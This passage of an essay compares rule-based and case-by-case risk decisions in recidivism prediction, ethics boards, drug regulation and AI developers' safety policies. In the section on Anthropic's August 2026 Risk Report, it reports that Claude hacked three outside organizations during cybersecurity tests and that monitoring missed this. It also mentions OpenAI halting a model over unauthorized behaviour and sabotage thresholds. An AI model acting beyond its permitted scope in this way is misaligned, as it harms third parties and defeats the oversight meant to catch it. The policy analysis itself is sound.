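*The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) pooled 118 samples covering about 45,000 people. It compared how well different methods separated people who committed another sexual offence from those who didn't. The gap between the two groups was 0.67 standard deviations for actuarial scales, 0.46 for structured professional judgement and 0.42 for unstructured judgement. On these figures, structured judgement without a formula was only slightly more accurate than unstructured judgement, although few of the samples tested the structured kind. In the few studies where evaluators could override an actuarial score, the overrides made the predictions less accurate.

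Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) found less of a difference when they compared nine tools, including the HCR-20 and a leading actuarial scale, in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction*. Almost all the tools predicted violence with similar, moderate accuracy. However, many studies of the HCR-20 test the sum of its ratings rather than the evaluator's final judgement, so they show that the list is useful but not that this judgement adds anything.

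### When structure doesn't help

Intelligence agencies teach a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

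Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with known correct probabilities, either with or without the technique. The trained analysts didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

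In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were better at telling which information was useful, yet slightly less accurate in their final probabilities. A review procedure could likewise improve people's answers to the separate questions without improving their verdict. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. An IRB could also average its members' estimates of harm, which only requires them to write down a number before they talk.

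In *Quantifying Effects of Automated Noise Auditing Notices and Decision Structuring*, Srinivasan (2022) had about 300 people recruited online read profiles of criminal defendants and predict who would reoffend. Some first answered reflective questions meant to structure their thinking, but this changed neither the noise nor the accuracy of their predictions. It did narrow the gap between Black and white defendants in how often a prediction of reoffending proved correct. The participants weren't professionals, and a few online questions only weakly resemble the full protocol, but the study shows that adding a step for reflection doesn't reliably reduce noise.

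### Coleman's comparison with juries

The mediating assessments protocol governs a single meeting. It does nothing to make a board's decisions consistent with its own past decisions or with those of other boards. This inconsistency is what most concerns Coleman, a law professor who had served on an IRB.

Coleman compares IRBs with the juries that decide negligence cases, which also have to judge whether somebody took a reasonable risk. A jury deliberates in private without a set method, gives no reasons, and ignores what other juries decided. People defend both institutions as a way of bringing in local values. Juries have better safeguards in some respects, since they represent the community more fully and a court can overturn an unreasonable verdict.

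Unstructured deliberation leaves room for error. Coleman cites an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. When told that 32% of surgical patients die, 44% chose radiation; when told that 68% survive, only 18% did. In a court trial, each side can present the facts in its own way, but an IRB relies mostly on the investigator's account.

Society has reasons to tolerate such flaws in a jury that don't apply to an IRB. A jury settles a dispute about something that has already happened, and both parties have had their say. An IRB decides about harm that is still avoidable, and the future volunteers aren't in the room. Coleman therefore thinks that IRBs should work more like judges and government agencies, and suggests four reforms:

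- **Reasoning from earlier cases.** A board that had accepted two punctures in a week would have to say what made a request for three different.
- **Written opinions.** Boards must currently record reasons when they reject or change a study, but usually not when they approve one, although only approved studies can hurt anyone.
- **Appeals.** Investigators would appeal only against refusals, so a higher panel should also review some approvals, such as those with several dissenting votes. Its decisions would bind the boards below it.
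- **Public rulemaking.** Federal agencies could settle common questions once, after inviting comments, for example which routine procedures count as minimal risk.

A board could depart from its earlier decisions, but it would have to explain why. This would reduce noise without forcing members to repeat past mistakes.

The first reform suits narrow questions better than the final weighing of risks and benefits. Past cases can help to define "minimal risk", but a decision that a study's risks are reasonable may depend on too many details to yield a usable rule. Coleman replies that such cases can still suggest how much weight to give a consideration such as a threat to privacy.

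The larger obstacle is the work of writing the opinions, indexing them and searching them for each new study, which is too much to ask of unpaid members. Staff might also write opinions that merely repeat the protocol, especially if they feared that a lawyer would quote those opinions after an injury. That fear has some basis, since interviews with jurors suggest that they resent companies that weighed risks against benefits in writing. A board could start smaller, with a paragraph of reasons each time it approves a study that poses more than minimal risk.

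### How drug regulators structure the decision

Drug regulators have gone further than IRBs in dividing up the work. Coleman describes how each specialist on an FDA review team writes a detailed evaluation of one aspect of a new drug, with conclusions. From 2013 the agency combined these evaluations in a common framework, a table with rows for the condition the drug treats, the existing treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. Reviewers fill in one column with the evidence and its uncertainties and another with their conclusions and reasons. They then write a summary that explains the decision.

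The first two rows affect how reviewers read the others. Reviewers use their judgement to conclude, for example, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of liver failure might be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer with no other treatment, but not in the tenth drug for hay fever.

The FDA considered going further by weighting every benefit and risk to produce one score, but rejected the idea in its 2013 plan, *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making*. Officials thought the weights would be debatable or even arbitrary, and that hiding them in a model would make a decision harder for outsiders to understand. They were willing to use numbers for parts of the assessment, such as how many patients a drug helps.

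The European Medicines Agency reached a similar position after a project that tested several methods. Its assessors use an "effects table", which lists the main good and bad effects of a drug, how large each one is compared with the alternative, and how certain the evidence is. The project's team thought a full numerical model should be reserved for difficult cases.

The FDA's objection to a single score is only partly convincing. A reviewer who approves a drug despite its harm to the liver has also given that harm some weight, but a critic can't tell how much from a written explanation. A scoring model like the one Bernabe and colleagues used for two psychiatric drugs can show the weight at which the verdict would change. An agency could publish that figure beside its summary and still decide by judgement.

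## Fixed thresholds and case-by-case decisions in AI deployment

FDA reviewers fill in the same table for every drug but decide each application on its own evidence. An AI developer can likewise wait until a model is ready and then weigh everything it knows about it. Or it can set a threshold in advance, along with the response required if the model crosses it, much as the ethics board set a limit of eight severe headaches before it saw the year's studies.

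Several AI developers began with fixed thresholds. Anthropic, which published the first such policy, has since moved a long way towards case-by-case decisions and has explained its reasons in some detail.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast. The second is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterwards whether, say, 50 was too fast on an icy road.

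Kaplow argues that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone does the work. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to study the problem first, while a standard takes more work to use because people have to guess what a court would think and courts have to settle each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

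Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours of staff time to write a good threshold and 10 hours to apply it to each model. Case-by-case review takes 100 hours to set up and 160 hours per model. The total hours are equal after six models, and the threshold saves time from then on. But if the technology changes so fast that the company has to rewrite the threshold after every four models, the threshold never saves time.

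The comparison with traffic law fails in one important respect, because a legislature sets the speed limit, other people drive, and a court judges them, whereas an AI company does all three jobs itself. A threshold appeals to outsiders mostly because the company committed to it before it had a finished model to sell. That commitment is worth much less if the company can change it once the model is finished.

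### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built its first policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It also promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

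The table gives the main changes since then, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Ties levels of capability to required safeguards |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Replaces tests named in advance with an argument that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Splits the threshold for AI research into two; drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
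| 2.2 (May 2025) | Narrows the group of insiders against whom ASL-3 security must protect |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Drops the implied pause; introduces Risk Reports and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Redefines two thresholds; confirms that the company may still choose to pause |

The move away from fixed rules began well before version 3.0. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving the tests (Anthropic, 2026). Rules often produce violations like this one, which probably made nobody less safe. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months.

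Other changes are harder to judge. Under version 1.0, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 required only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level the company had described, didn't call for ASL-3. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the company corrected a mistake or relaxed a rule as its models approached the threshold.

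The timing of version 2.2 was especially awkward because in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it decided that they didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned, sensibly, that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees. But to avoid suspicion, it could have applied the looser rule only to later models.

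### What the thresholds achieved

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that the thresholds had pushed it to develop better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The thresholds worked less well for determining whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

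The threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, relying heavily on a survey of 16 of its employees. The company admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In both cases Anthropic, to its credit, acted as though the model might have crossed the threshold. It applied the biological safeguards, and for Opus 4.6 it published a report on the risk of sabotage, which was close to what the threshold would have required. This suggests that an ambiguous threshold can still work if the required response is not too burdensome. The requirements at the later safety levels were much harder to meet. One security standard that Anthropic mentions, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" according to the RAND report that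 defined it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It also complained that governments had been slow to act and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid".

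Fixed thresholds can also discourage honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, explain that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

Anthropic was candid in admitting this, but the admission also counts against the new design. If the prospect of a costly pause might bias people when they judge whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, it might also bias them when they judge whether the model's benefits justify its risks. The second question leaves more room for judgement, and outsiders would find a biased answer harder to detect.

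The competition argument is more persuasive, since one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals are only a few months behind. But it depends on the claim that the world is better off with Anthropic among the leading AI companies, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The older versions also contained an escape clause. Version 1.0 let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise to pause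 was weaker than many readers believed, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

### How version 3.4 works

The current policy still has thresholds. Next to each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
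| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
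| A model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe much likelier | Describe its abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that it won't |
| Models automate or dramatically speed up research and development | Pursue security projects, record all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models' own goals |

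A "strong argument" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough.

Even the most exact threshold in the policy requires a lot of judgement. Anthropic will count research as dramatically accelerated if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

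In July, Anthropic clarified that the doubling must be an increase over past progress. If progress without AI's help had slowed to threefold a year, and AI brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed because it would expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That expectation may be right, but it is a forecast. The company has changed its thresholds for AI research in four of the seven versions since it introduced them, and says that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

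### The risk-benefit determination

Anthropic makes the policy's case-by-case judgements in its Risk Reports. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place. It must also estimate each kind of remaining risk and the overall risk, and give a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its competitors are dangerous anyway, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs and describe what the company has done to promote regulation.

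This resembles what an IRB has to find, but the timing differs because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering many models at once. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also publish a separate analysis, but that analysis only has to cover the risks. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review certain past decisions to use models internally and consider whether they still seem reasonable, which provides useful feedback that few ethics boards have.

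The first determination, in the February 2026 report, was brief. Anthropic rated three of its four main risks as very low and the risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Given these ratings, it wrote in the report's summary that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company able to do potentially beneficial things.

Almost any release that keeps Anthropic competitive would provide that benefit, so the argument could support a fairly dangerous model as well as a safe one. A critic can use Steel's ratio to work out how much worse the figures would have to be for a study to fail, but Anthropic's summary doesn't give the level of risk that would have changed the answer.

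The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally apply the standard when they approve the reports, and they also propose any changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the trust.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises to delay, but they depend on what other developers are doing. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic also expects that it often won't know enough to tell which case it is in.

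### The case for and against the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought removing the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas publishing a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is high and defends the release anyway may not. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them. Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

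They became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They had never thought a pause was very likely. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

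This position would be reasonable if those were the only choices. But Williams and Freund also suggest firm commitments that would have been a small burden, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, or setting a minimum number of staff for the safety goals. Anthropic could have given up the promise to pause and still adopted these.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act as if a threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously dangerous. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

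He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, particularly when a release is pending, and that companies should make some real sacrifices to keep their rules. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, so his complaint is less about their past judgement than about what will ensure they keep deciding well.

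The older policies may not have been very rule-like. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' policies before version 3.0 came out, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each competitor would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

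### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company confirmed the change when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after it had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

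Unusually, Anthropic didn't think its own argument required the higher rating. It wrote that the arguments in the report "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", which Mowshowitz quotes and disputes.

Anthropic's argument has the form of a calculation, though it gives the levels in words rather than numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that the safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds the three results.

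| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and widespread | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to some situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

Reviewers can't multiply "low" by "somewhat low" without assigning numbers to the words, and the result depends heavily on which numbers they choose. For the known kind, the probability is close to 1. If harm is measured as a share of a full catastrophe and "low" means 1 in 100 both times, the expected harm is about 1 in 10,000 of a catastrophe. If "low" means 1 in 10, it is about 1 in 100.

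The separate ratings can also be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic argues at several points that it would probably have noticed serious misbehaviour. But Mowshowitz points out that the company failed to notice the three hacks until OpenAI's problems prompted it to review its records. If monitoring is worse than Anthropic believed, unknown misalignment is more likely and the safeguards will prevent less harm. Raising the overall rating was a sensible way to allow for this shared weakness.

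Under a strict threshold policy, Anthropic might have missed the warning. The company had never made hacking a formal category of risk, and version 3.0 dropped its references to cyber operations. With a case-by-case assessment, the company could respond to an incident that its list of dangers didn't cover.

Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" but the risk from misalignment deliberately built into a model "low", even though a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The company could reply that "very low" referred only to accidental misalignment, but then the rating would have left out a danger that Anthropic itself considered greater. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but he noted that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these levels.

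The effect of the higher rating is also unclear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company didn't plan to release its strongest internal model but wasn't slowing development broadly. Under an if-then policy, a rise in level would normally require some response. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in this case Anthropic concluded that it still passed the cost-benefit test.

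The company also raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on these contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap may not have violated the letter of the older policy, which allowed different safeguards for trusted users. But the original assessors had rated a safer arrangement than the one the company was running, and a fixed threshold would not have prevented that mistake.

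### Stopping without crossing a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is based on thresholds, but one of the company's most visible decisions this year doesn't seem to have depended on them. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI said the model had fallen slightly short of the bar.

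Neither explanation mentions a threshold that the model had crossed. The two designs are compatible here because a threshold normally sets a minimum. A company that must add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level may still hold back a model that hasn't reached it. A threshold removes the freedom to be more lenient. OpenAI chose to be stricter in the Astra decision, so that decision doesn't show how it would use that freedom.

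"The bar" could mean a fixed limit or a case-by-case judgement. If OpenAI had a definite limit on unauthorized behaviour, it could publish the limit and the model's score. If researchers simply thought the behaviour was too bad for a model of that ability, they made a judgement much like an ethics board's, perhaps a very good one. The decision would be the same either way, but outsiders could predict the next one only if there were a definite limit.

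Two months later, Anthropic made a similar choice, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as a way to meet a higher standard. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase a good part of any lead Anthropic had.

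This is some evidence against the fear that the company would never slow down without a promise to do so, and slight evidence against the argument that a developer would lose too much by waiting while its competitors carry on. But Anthropic chose the timing and length of the delay. Its willingness to accept a short delay that it thought it could manage is only weak evidence that it would accept a long one.

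### Safety cases and reviews by stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, puts more weight on safety cases and on reviews at different stages of a model's development. With a capability threshold, the company can usually proceed until somebody shows that the model has crossed it. A safety case instead requires somebody to show that the model is safe enough for a particular use, so doubtful evidence counts against going ahead.

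In practice, how strict case-by-case review is depends on how strong an argument the company requires. A committee that accepts arguments like the one METR found inadequate in Anthropic's February report won't be stricter than one that uses fixed thresholds.

A company that reviews a model in stages might let 20 employees use it under close monitoring and, after a month, decide whether to give it to 2,000. Anthropic did something like this with its strongest internal model, which it first used only where it had better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that the review before internal use was much shorter than a full one, consisted mostly of discussions, and relied on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come before internal use, because staff may give a model access to sensitive systems long before the public sees it.

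### Risk acceptance in the European Union

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In one step of the safety and security chapter, a company decides whether the large-scale risks from its model are acceptable.

The company must define tiers for each risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, although the company may add other criteria, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has already reached. The company then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

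In Kaplow's terms, the code is a standard that requires each company to write a rule. This makes sense when regulators know less about the models than developers do, and the written rule gives regulators something definite to check. Its weakness is that each company sets its own tiers, and two companies could set them very differently.

Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized this document for having no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

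### Thresholds stated as numbers

Most thresholds for AI describe what a model can do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss thresholds that instead state how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

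Other industries already use fixed thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should be extremely improbable, meaning a chance of around one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can estimate that chance without flying a billion hours by testing individual parts thousands of times and calculating how likely several are to fail together.

AI developers have much less to calculate from. Suppose a company sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. By the rule of thumb used earlier for drug reactions, the company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the risk was that low. It would have to build its estimate from assumptions instead.

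For instance, a company might assume that 50 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If a model raises that chance to 3 in 10,000, the yearly probability of a successful attempt goes from about 0.5% to 1.5%. A company that had promised to add no more than one percentage point would be at its limit. If there were really 100 such groups, which no test of the model could reveal, the increase would be two points and the company would have broken its promise.

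Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore don't recommend that companies base each release decision directly on such numbers for now. They want companies to choose an acceptable level of risk first, use it to set the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They add that regulators would have more legitimacy than companies in deciding how much risk the public should bear.

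A company could also attach rough numbers to its verbal ratings. If Anthropic had defined "very low" as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and "low" as less than 1 in 1,000, readers of the August report could have seen that the upper limit had risen tenfold. They could have asked whether the benefits had also grown, or whether the company would have accepted the higher risk in February.

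## Whether written procedures reveal judgement or hide it

If Anthropic put numbers on its risk ratings, outsiders would have more to argue with. But people who distrust written procedures would worry that the numbers made the ratings look more solid than they are. In their view, a committee usually exercises real discretion, often on grounds that nobody could fully set out, and then issues a document that makes its choice look like a finding. Someone who would have argued with an opinion may accept a score, so the committee keeps its discretion and faces less criticism. This doesn't require dishonesty, since committee members may believe in the score too.

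### Ratings that look like measurements

Many organizations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into a single rating. Suppose an ethics board uses one and measures severity by the days an injured volunteer would spend in hospital.

| Chance of the harm | Minor (under 2 days) | Moderate (2 to 20 days) | Severe (over 20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
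| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The board rates five possible harms. The expected days, which the matrix doesn't show, are the chance multiplied by the length of the stay.

| Harm | Chance | Days in hospital | Expected days per volunteer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 18 | 1.62 | Medium |
| B | 8% | 19 | 1.52 | Medium |
| C | 2% | 25 | 0.50 | High |
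| D | 1.5% | 30 | 0.45 | High |
| E | 1.2% | 3 | 0.04 | Medium |

Harms A and E get the same rating, although volunteers lose about 45 times as many days to A as to E on average. Harm C gets a higher rating than A, although its expected number of days lost is less than a third of A's.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such faults are common. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can do worse than chance when the likelier harms are the milder ones, as with A to D. Whenever the board compares a medium harm with a high one among those four, the matrix puts them in the wrong order. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that likelier harms are quite often milder in practice.

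The board's members never discussed whether to worry more about long hospital stays than the multiplication suggests. A defender of the matrix could argue, perhaps rightly, that they should, but whoever drew the line between moderate and severe at 20 days made that decision for them. With a line at 15 days, A and B would also have been rated high. Cox advises using matrices cautiously, and only with a careful explanation of the judgements built into them.

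Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and favours replacing matrices entirely with fully quantitative methods. One problem is doing arithmetic on ranks. If a board scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, an unlikely catastrophe gets 10 (2 × 5) and a moderately likely, moderate injury gets 9 (3 × 3). The closeness of these scores is meaningful only if a severity of 5 is exactly five-thirds as bad as a 3, and nobody has checked whether it is.

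Fully quantitative methods need numbers that a board may not have. Rid and colleagues' scale of harms is a reasonable compromise because it sorts severity into categories but keeps likelihood as a number.

Scores from AI safety tests can mislead too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that minor design choices, such as the arrangement of answer options, can change results. A test can also measure the wrong thing precisely. For example, a model that refused every question about suicide could do well on a test that counted refusals, yet fail to direct anyone to help.

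### Numbers as a defence against distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that distrust of officials often leads them to adopt numerical rules. He calls quantification a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, developed increasingly detailed rules for comparing costs with benefits over several decades as it faced opposition from railways, power companies and rival agencies. French state engineers were more secure and could rely more openly on their own judgement.

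The Oregon fellowship committee that accepted Dawes's points system only when it had to defend funding cuts fits this account.

Porter's history explains why a committee under attack would want a number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. Distrust can be a good reason for a rule, since an engineer who must apply the same method to every dam has less room to favour a senator's home state. But a suspicious audience rewards figures that are easy to defend, so an official has a reason to count the cost of the concrete and leave out the value of the flooded valley. Similarly, an ethics board that feared a lawsuit might carefully record the number of blood draws and write little about whether the study's question was worth asking.

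### Reasons written after the verdict

A form can also conceal a judgement if somebody decides first and fills it in afterwards. In Bernabe and colleagues' comparison of two psychiatric drugs, lowering one weight is enough to reverse the result. A committee member who already preferred the new drug could try several weights until it scored higher, then report only the final table. Nobody could tell that table from one by a member who chose the same weight before seeing any totals.

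The best-known case of this kind is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing its safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot duct and prevented the crew's deaths.

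Anyone who writes a safety case can make this mistake, because they are given the conclusion before they start. A team asked to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for reassuring evidence, such as 30 years of flights, but would probably spend more time looking at the ducts if asked how the aircraft might catch fire. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" and wanted them to be short and easy to understand. OpenAI, which is now giving safety cases more weight, could apply the idea by having a second team argue that a model is too dangerous to release.

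### Checking compliance instead of safety

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues that when auditors can't easily judge an organization's work, they check its systems for controlling the work instead. The organization then learns to produce whatever they can check, and everybody may be reassured without finding out whether the work is any good. Ontario's hospitals, for instance, reported almost perfect compliance with the surgical checklist, but deaths didn't fall significantly.

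Under its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review is still useful, because a company that skips its own steps under pressure may skip important ones. But the reviewer could confirm that experts drafted a Risk Report, colleagues criticized it and the chief executive approved it, even if the report's reasoning was poor.

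A count of violations also gives little idea of how dangerous they were. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It also hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required.

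The delay in testing could hardly have hurt anyone. But a test without the basic techniques might underestimate what a model can do, and Anthropic might then release the model with too few safeguards. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal in every case, and it may well have been right. Still, an auditor who only counted lapses would treat the late test and the weak test as equally serious.

Oversight of ethics boards has a similar problem. Baugh and colleagues note that each institutional review board (IRB) has complete discretion over how it analyses risks and benefits. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, called on the health department and the FDA to improve their oversight of IRBs and to look into ways of measuring how well the boards protect people.

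That recommendation is the more interesting one, because extra inspections alone might tell the government very little. An inspector can see from the minutes that enough members attended and voted, but a board could keep tidy minutes of a meeting at which nobody compared the risks with the benefits. Lidz and colleagues often recorded that omission.

### What outsiders can do with a written argument

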